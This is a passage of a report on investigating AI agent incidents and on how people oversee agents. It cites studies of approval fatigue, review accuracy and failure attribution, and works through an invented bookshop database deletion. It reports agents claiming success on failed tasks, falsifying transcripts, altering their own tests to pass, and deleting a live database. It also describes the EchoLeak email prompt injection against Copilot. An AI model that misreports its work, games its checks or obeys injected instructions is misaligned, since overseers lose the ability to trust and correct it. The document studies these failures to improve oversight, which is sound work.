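Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. They could identify a system factor and a contextual factor from public information. The system factor was that the scaffolding did not filter the malicious input or block the harmful output, and the contextual factor was that an attacker could put text in an inbox that Copilot read. They could not identify the cognitive error. The model may have mistaken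 the hidden commands for the user's, or it may have recognised that they were not the user's and complied anyway. An investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to determine which happened.

### Older methods of accident investigation

The framework borrows from the study of human error. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the preconditions for it, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. They might trace a pilot's slip to fatigue, then to a supervisor's roster, then to a company's staffing policy. The framework's three categories for agents have no direct equivalent of the last two levels. Much of the explanation for the July 2026 case lay in what OpenAI's responders knew and had the authority to do, which doesn't fit easily into any of the three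 categories.

Engineers have long used fault trees for machines. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through the failures that could produce it, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and "or" where one is enough. This method suits hardware whose parts fail in a limited number of known ways. Fault trees are also useful for an agent's permissions and safeguards, but nobody can list all the ways a model might misread a request.

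The systems approach of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The investigator asks who or what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information they had, and why their actions seemed reasonable at the time. These questions cover the approvers and managers whom the agent framework leaves out, so the two are best used together.

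### Why agents differ from ordinary software and human suspects

Agent failures are harder to reproduce and diagnose than failures in ordinary software. Ordinary software usually does the same thing given the same input and state, and it often crashes with an error message that points to the fault. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed agent runs often finish without any hard error signal. Runs also vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random and websites and other parts of their environment change. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon solved coding tasks in 10.1% of its attempts, but it solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries.

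A single replay proves little. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, an investigator who replays the incident five times has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Investigators need to run each condition many times and compare how often the fault appears. Even then, replays show what the model tends to do in that situation, which may not explain what happened in the original run.

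Investigators can't rerun a human suspect's actions at all, so agents are easier to study in this respect. Interviews are less useful with agents, however. A model asked afterwards why it deleted a file produces new text from whatever record is in its context, and that text is at best another hypothesis. The chain of thought at least dates from the time of the action, but it can mislead too. Agents can also falsify other parts of a transcript, as some did in the July 2026 case.

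An agent's final report is particularly weak evidence. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It failed 71 of them and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failed runs. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent never declared that it had failed, and only three of the 64 false claims mentioned an obstacle. The researchers found no evidence of strategic deception.

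The chain of thought in these runs was often more informative than the agent's report. In 59 of the 71 failures, it contained phrases of a kind the researchers had listed in advance as signs of difficulty, such as "going in circles". In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. But such phrases also appeared in 45% of the successful runs, which were shorter. An investigator can therefore use them to decide where to look, but not as proof that something went wrong.

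This was one system built on one model, but newer results from coding are similar. Zeng and colleagues labelled 2,157 final reports by nine frontier models. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. Steps with such a report failed the hidden tests only slightly less often than steps overall (57% compared with 65%). The models varied from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7, so it is worth finding out how reliable a given model's reports are. Tests that the agent wrote are also poor confirmation, because they reflect its misunderstandings. In one run, an agent reversed the order of a command's arguments to pass its own test, even though this contradicted the specification in its workspace.

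An agent's report can agree with everything in its transcript and still be false. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers showed a forged success message to an agent returning an item to an online shop. The agent finished without checking the status of the order. Only a record from the shop could have shown an investigator that the return never happened.

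### Locating the decisive error in a transcript

Several research groups have asked people and models to find the step where a failed run went wrong. Most of this work concerns systems in which several agents take turns on a shared task. The failures are wrong answers on test questions rather than harmful incidents, but the task of reading through a run is similar.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake in a failed run that, if corrected, would have led the run to succeed. In the corrected run, everything before the mistake stays the same, a correct action replaces the mistaken one, and the later steps change accordingly. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

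Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 systems. They spent 23 to 31 hours each and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers, which they settled by discussion. The definition depends on what would have happened in a corrected run, but the experts judged this by reading and discussion, without running the corrected version. Language models did badly on the same material. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best score for naming the step was 14.2%.

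Missing records explain part of the difficulty. The logs in that collection record what each agent wrote but not the inputs it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the cases can't be settled reliably from such logs. They built a set of 220 failures with complete records. A model given the inputs and system details as well as the outputs found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% from outputs alone. Letting the model re-run parts of the system raised this to 33%. The scores are modest and the models tested are no longer current, but the gain from fuller records is large.

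Chen, Wang and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it, the decisive error is the second agent's, because the system could have recovered until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the cause would normally be the invented fact, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Two careful investigators could therefore agree on what happened but blame different steps.

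People disagree even when they apply the same instructions. In their first independent round, the annotators on the Chen and Wang team reached an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to failure across 289 transcripts. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The longer transcripts averaged 33 steps and took about 31 minutes each.

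Many failures have no single root cause, according to In and colleagues. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code, so they disagree about the step where the failure began. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on such questions, so clearer rules would probably remove some of the disagreement.

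*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types, in groups such as poor specification and weak checking of results. Although sorting failures is simpler than finding their causes, the annotators reached an agreement score of 0.88 only after several rounds of refining the definitions. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the same categories, but the categories may still not identify the true causes.

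AI models also disagree about root causes. *ReCast* (2026) used three AI judges to find the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and people had to settle 384.

Investigators should choose a rule for what counts as the cause and write it down. A second person should independently mark the step in the transcript that caused the incident. If the two people mark different steps, both may belong in the report as contributing factors.

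### What published response guides add

Explaining a model's behaviour can take weeks, and the organisation has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) summarises a 2024 guidebook by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan for this period before deployment. It also recommends that the organisation's policy include procedures for reproducing and verifying an incident, a chain of custody (a record of who has handled each piece of evidence) and guidance on when to watch a system and when to stop it. Watching an agent may produce better evidence but allow further harm.

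*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adapts computer security's standard incident response life cycle to AI. Its stages are preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a final review that does not assign blame. Each foreseeable type of incident has a playbook with severity criteria, steps for containment and recovery, and prepared messages to those affected. The framework also sets out in advance who decides what. In its sample table, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, while an AI engineer carries out and is accountable for the technical investigation. This is efficient, but somebody else should review the findings if the engineer built the system.

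CoSAI arranges its detailed incident categories largely by type of attack, but 95% of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents that In-Q-Tel analyzed in 2021 did not involve an attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before modern agents, so the share may have changed. Investigators should still treat ordinary malfunction as a serious possibility from the outset.

### A worked example: the wrong database

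In an invented example, an online bookshop in Berlin has two databases, orders-a and orders-b. Until Monday, orders-a served customers and orders-b was a copy for testing. On Monday the staff swapped their roles, but nobody updated the internal wiki. On Thursday an engineer asks an agent to delete the test copy to save money. Soon afterwards an alert shows that the website can't load any orders. In its last message, the agent says it has deleted the test copy and that the live database is unaffected.

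The person on duty confirms that the outage is real, rates it as severe and suspends the agent's credentials. Before anyone restarts a server, the investigator copies the transcript, the tool-call log, the cloud log, the approval log and the wiki page as the agent received it, and notes the model version and settings. Engineers restore the orders from a backup only after the investigator has saved these records.

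The cloud log uses UTC, while the transcript uses Berlin time, which is an hour ahead. Once the investigator has converted the times, the events fit together:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:32 | Engineer asks the agent to delete the test copy | Transcript |
| 09:34 | Agent reads the wiki page, which describes orders-b as the test copy | Transcript, wiki log |
| 09:36 | Cloud service returns a list of databases labelled "live" or "test"; the scaffolding shortens the list and cuts off the labels | Tool-call log, transcript |
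| 09:37 | Agent writes that orders-b is the one to delete | Transcript |
| 09:40 | Scaffolding asks the engineer to approve the deletion of orders-b; the engineer approves in four seconds | Approval log |
| 09:41 | Cloud service deletes orders-b | Cloud log, tool-call log |
| 09:42 | Agent reports success | Transcript |
| 09:44 | Website alert | Monitoring log |

The agent departed from its task at 09:37, when it chose the wrong target. The investigator writes down five possible explanations: somebody else used the agent's credentials, the wiki page contained a malicious instruction, the outdated page misled the agent, the agent had no warning because the labels were missing, or the agent had the right information but misread it.

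The logs rule out three of these explanations. The same request number appears in the tool-call log and the cloud log, so the deletion came from this agent's session. The saved wiki page contains no hidden instruction. The agent can't have misread the labels, because the transcript shows that they never reached the model.

To test the other two, the investigator builds an isolated copy of the system with dummy databases and runs the task 20 times in each of four conditions. The agent deletes the live database in 17 runs with the original inputs, four with the labels restored, one with the wiki page corrected, and none with both changes. In the other three runs with the original inputs, the agent first checked which database had customers connected to it, which shows that it could have identified the live database with the information and tools it had.

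The investigator then interviews the engineer, who explains that the approval request showed only the name orders-b and that they remembered it as the test copy. The findings are as follows:

- It is confirmed that the agent deleted the live database, that its credentials allowed this, and that the scaffolding had removed the labels.
- Very probably the outdated page (a contextual factor) led it to choose orders-b, and the missing labels (a system factor) made the error more likely. The replays support both conclusions.
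- The agent drew a conclusion from insufficient information and did not check it, which is a cognitive error. Why it checked in some runs and not in others is unknown.
- The approval request probably contributed by not showing what the database was for. This rests largely on the engineer's memory.

The decisive error is the agent's choice at 09:37 according to Zhang and colleagues' rule, but arguably the approval at 09:40 according to Chen, Wang and colleagues' rule, if the engineer counts as part of the system. If a report named only one of these, the company would fix only half of the problem.

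Each step in this case depended on a skill that a trainee could lack:

| Skill | Step that needs it | Mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which records exist and what will destroy them | Preserving evidence | Engineers restart the server and lose the tool-call log, so nobody can show that the labels were cut off |
| Reconciling clocks and identifiers across logs | Building the timeline | The deletion seems to come 51 minutes before the agent's session, and suspicion falls on a colleague |
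| Comparing the transcript with the task | Marking the departure | The investigator starts from the deletion and misses the choice made four minutes earlier |
| Understanding what scaffolding does to a model's inputs | Forming explanations | The investigator sees the labels in the cloud service's reply and concludes that the agent ignored them |
| Keeping several explanations open | Forming explanations | The investigation stops at the outdated wiki page, and the scaffolding stays broken |
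| Checking an agent's statements against outside records | Testing explanations | The team believes the final message and goes looking for an outside attacker |
| Designing replays and reading small numbers | Testing explanations | One replay happens to go well, and the investigator clears the wiki page |
| Interviewing people without blaming them | Explaining human decisions | The engineer says only that they checked the request, and its missing detail goes unnoticed |
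| Matching confidence to evidence | Writing findings | The report presents the engineer's memory as being as certain as the cloud log |

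## How well people without special training spot agent errors

Several recent experiments give an idea of how well people spot agent errors without training, which is the baseline that training has to improve on. In most of them, people either reviewed an agent's finished work or approved its actions one at a time, and both tasks are narrower than a full investigation. Many participants were programmers or worked for technology companies, so "untrained" here means only that nobody had taught them how to check an agent.

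### Reviewing an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart ended in an error. The participant had read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser showed two. Five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers also ended in an error. In the hardest task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts went wrong. Six times the agent could not find the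 price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

These error counts partly reflect how hard the tasks were for the agent. The second study measured reviewing more directly. Participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct, using one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

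When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But a sensible plan can contain a bad step. An agent might open the right aquarium's website, look up both kinds of ticket and do the sums correctly, but use a child's price that it guessed. A flowchart makes the sensible plan prominent and can easily hide the guess. Leaving the process out is not a good solution, because participants also found errors by noticing missing steps.

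In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full transcript and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Their accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

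The researchers express such differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for sample size. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For example, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at an average of 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 1.34 and the correction factor is 0.96, so g = 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85.

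| Effect of the new display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judgements | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants correctly found an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 seconds before. With so few participants, the estimates for accuracy, speed and misplaced confidence are all rough. The true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed includes zero. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and just barely. That rise is still a reason not to judge a new review tool by how sure its users feel.

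### Where checking breaks down

People can also check an agent's work extensively and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions.

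Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. They did at least one check beyond the automatic ones in 65 cases, so they rarely failed because they did nothing. But they looked into a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of these and went on to fix the defect in 26. They fixed the remaining 2 of the 28 defects in other ways.

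In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the error. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

Participants did not appear to know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to notice. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of more than 100 developers working with coding agents failed to detect it.

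### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The largest dataset on such decisions comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 runs, and the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of cloud passwords. The most-missed command, which players approved 64.7% of the time, ran a script called "analyze". The script's contents, including a line that sent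 data to an outside address, were visible just above the prompt.

Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. A player can catch every threat by refusing every command, so the catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

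The figure of one third is a poor estimate of how people perform at work, because the game's conditions distort it in different directions:

- Players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They may know more about security than the average user, but they had nothing to lose. Keen players may also account for many of the runs.
- The clock rewarded quick decisions, which probably increased mistakes of both kinds.
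- About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work. Players who expect threats will probably catch more of them, and block more safe commands, than someone whose agent has behaved well for months.

Comparisons between commands are more reliable, since players faced them all under much the same conditions.

For the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

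Approval fatigue would produce that decline. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic published the result to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automated filter, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

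Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified. Plans may also need changes more often, but people may find a plan in plain language easier to judge than a line of code.

People without special training can miss many agent errors even when the actions are described in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, all described in everyday terms. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for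 four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked them about.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

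Evidence from everyday use suggests that many people let agents act without close review. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The answers are self-reported and the sample does not represent all developers, but the finding compares two habits of the same people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) thought that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one.

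### Better prompts and earlier control

Even a careful approver sometimes can't tell from the approval prompt that an action is harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices, and the agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

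Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to compare four kinds of approval prompt. Each of their 80 volunteers used one kind for 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
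| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts, which more than doubled the time they took. Organising the facts may also have helped, but the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Half of the requests were malicious, so people may do worse at work, where attacks are rare and the extra reading seems pointless.

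People can also exert control before an agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The strategy affected how often people met problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Interviews suggested that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise a risky moment as one that needed judgement. The 17 experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) likewise set limits and planned with their agents beforehand, as well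 as watching and reviewing them.

Live supervision does have benefits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants faced websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they ended a task that looked wrong. But the screen was split between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly.

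### Domain knowledge in a biology laboratory

Some errors are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the subject. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. They say an overseer needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, which largely cover two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, epistemic access and causal power. Intervention depends on the other three, but developers of the systems they observed put most effort into intervention, for example by adding confirmation prompts, and neglected knowledge and observation.

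In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A reviewer who didn't know why variation between individual flies matters could have read the same steps and seen nothing wrong.

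Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first checked a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He also knew to look for a subtler error, in which every label is off by one frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers video frames from zero, and MATLAB, another programming language, which numbers them from one. The program still runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

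These few cases come from one laboratory, so they don't indicate how common such errors are, but they illustrate how a specialist can check a long analysis quickly by looking at a few telling details. Reading everything is seldom realistic. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Even people who work closely with agents miss errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the person working with a team of agents detected 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in two experiments and 26% in a third, although the agents also caught errors themselves.

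### Which failures training could fix

The most promising skill to train is choosing what to check. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks seemed to address the task's actual risks, and they recognised the defects significantly more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from participants guessing that the study contained traps. Both rounds took place in the same session, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts.

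Seeing or hearing about an agent's failures is probably not enough to keep people careful. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent did one task correctly in between, participants fixed 1 of 11. The size of the drop is very uncertain because only six people were in the second group, but it suggests that trainees need a method for choosing tests more than a reminder to be careful. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents, but awareness clearly did not make this group careful.

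It also seems possible to train people not to trust a process just because it looks reasonable. An instructor can teach them to pick out the facts an answer depends on and check each against a source other than the agent's account, but none of these experiments tested such a course. Overconfidence may be harder to reduce. Participants' average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 after they saw their results, though they got feedback on only three tasks.

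Domain knowledge takes much longer to acquire. In the programming study, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern suggests that a short course on agents can't replace knowledge of the work being checked. For an incident in a biology laboratory, pairing an investigator with a biologist would be quicker than training one person in both fields.

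Training is a poor fix for other failures. If an approval prompt omits where a file came from, the approver needs a better prompt. If people see hundreds of requests a day, the obvious remedies are to send fewer requests, filter them automatically or limit what the agent can do. Investigators are less exposed to both problems, but they still have to decide which of many checks would reveal the fault, often in a field they don't know well.

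## How expertise in incident response develops

Experienced responders often know what to check first before they can explain why. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement in firefighters, nurses and chess players, and more recently in the engineers who keep large websites running. Their findings are a useful guide to how someone might become expert at investigating agents, but agent investigators see fewer cases and get worse feedback than people in most of these fields.

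### How experts decide under time pressure

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option and needed no others, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

Klein calls this process recognition-primed decision-making. The commander recognises the fire as similar to earlier ones, and a plausible action comes to mind. They then imagine carrying it out in this building. If it seems likely to work, they do it. If they see a problem, they adjust the plan or, if they can't easily do that, turn to the next most plausible action. Researchers have since found the same process in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

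The process relies on a large store of remembered patterns. The fire commanders had built theirs over more than a decade, and one estimate for chess masters is 50,000 to 100,000. However, researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, because few of these jobs have a score like a chess rating. The model is therefore better evidence of how respected people decide than of how often they are right.

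Someone triaging an alert is in much the same position as a fire commander. An investigator has more time than either, and more reason to distrust the first idea that comes to mind. A commander can soon see that a plan is failing because the fire is still spreading, but a wrong explanation of an agent's behaviour may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Finding out what experts notice

Experts are often unaware of the cues that guide them, so asking them for their method doesn't work well. In a cognitive task analysis, a researcher takes an expert back through a specific incident and asks what they noticed at each point and what else affected their judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Interviews revealed a range of cues. Some had not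 yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff.

Software engineers who describe a difficult outage usually list the dashboards they opened and the machines they restarted, according to *The Secret Lives of SREs* (Maguire, 2020), a talk based on three years of studying teams during outages. They don't explain how they knew what to do when the data were ambiguous, or whom to ask for help.

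Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, looked for this missing part in an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, on 4 December 2014. The team responsible for Etsy's personalised homepage had just sat down to a lunchtime session about it. Reports that the homepage was failing began to arrive from several sources six minutes later, according to a blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020). The engineers first looked for a recent change that coincided with the failure, and widened the search when no change seemed to fit. They also favoured explanations that resembled a recent outage or one that had been memorably hard to solve.

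Looking for a recent change is a good habit with agents too, but more things can change, including the model version, the system prompt, permissions and any document the agent reads. In the invented bookshop case, the important change was that staff had swapped two databases without updating the wiki. The preference for familiar explanations is riskier. A team that spent last month on an agent hijacked by a malicious web page may see hijacking in the next case too. Allspaw studied one outage at one company, so we can't tell from the thesis how often either habit leads to the right answer.

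Incident response also takes skills that have little to do with diagnosis. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, resolving an outage depends on rapid, smooth coordination, and the engineers paged first are only a small fraction of the people involved. Responders also have to make trade-offs. For example, restarting a server may restore service sooner but destroy evidence of what went wrong. Maguire and Hebert (2025) write in *Navigating Tradeoffs in Software Failures* that the profession puts very little emphasis on teaching engineers to judge such trade-offs.

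### Mental models go out of date

Recognising a familiar problem and imagining the effect of an action both depend on a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system is built and what it will do next. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026), a practitioner's account of why incident response is hard, points out that nobody understands the whole of a modern software system. Different teams own different parts, and incidents tend to involve several parts.

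In 2017 a consortium called SNAFUcatchers held a workshop for about 20 people. *Winter storm STELLA* describes how each partner sent a team of practitioners, who presented an anomaly they had dealt with and how they had resolved it. The resulting report starts from the fact that nobody can see running software directly. Engineers infer what it is doing from dashboards, logs and the output of commands. *STELLA* (2020), a summary of the report, concludes that their mental models of the software are "sure to be incomplete, buggy, and quickly become stale". A surprise is often the first sign that a model is wrong. According to ACM Queue, colleagues' models of the same system also differ depending on their role and experience.

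The engineer in the bookshop case approved the deletion in four seconds because they remembered orders-b as the test copy, which it had been until three days earlier. A similar error can last longer when the system consists of agents that are new to everyone. For instance, the outside investigators of the July 2026 incident mistook the agent PHASEONE for a stage of a project until their third visit.

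Investigators have to rely on mental models of the system, but they can learn to expect those models to go out of date. Before relying on a belief, a trainee can ask when anyone last confirmed it. Having two people sketch the system separately and compare their sketches also helps, because colleagues' models differ.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while much of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work was on intuition that failed, such as his own confident but nearly worthless predictions about which Israeli soldiers would make good officers. In their joint paper, they agree on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning identifiable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of an action. People must also have enough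 opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

Firefighting and nursing meet these conditions fairly well, but predicting the price of a single share does not, because any publicly known cue would already be reflected in the price. Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of judgement someone is making, since people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

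Agent incidents only partly meet the conditions. Some cues are stable because they concern the systems around the agent. A deletion that appears in a cloud log but not in the transcript means the same thing whichever model was running. Cues in the agent's own words are much weaker. In the desktop experiment described earlier, for example, phrases suggesting difficulty were common in both successful and failed runs.

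Developers also replace their models every few months, and a cue that worked for the old model may not work for the new one. Current models differ widely, for example, in how often they report a failed coding step as complete, so an investigator who learned to trust one model's reports could often be wrong about another's. Computer forensics has a milder version of this problem. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US standards agency NIST, notes that the meaning of traces on a computer can change when developers revise the software that left them.

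Practice is also scarce, because few people will investigate even two incidents like that of July 2026. By contrast, many companies have software problems that need human intervention several times a week, and some have them several times a day, according to ACM Queue. An on-call engineer at one of these companies can see hundreds of cases within a few years.

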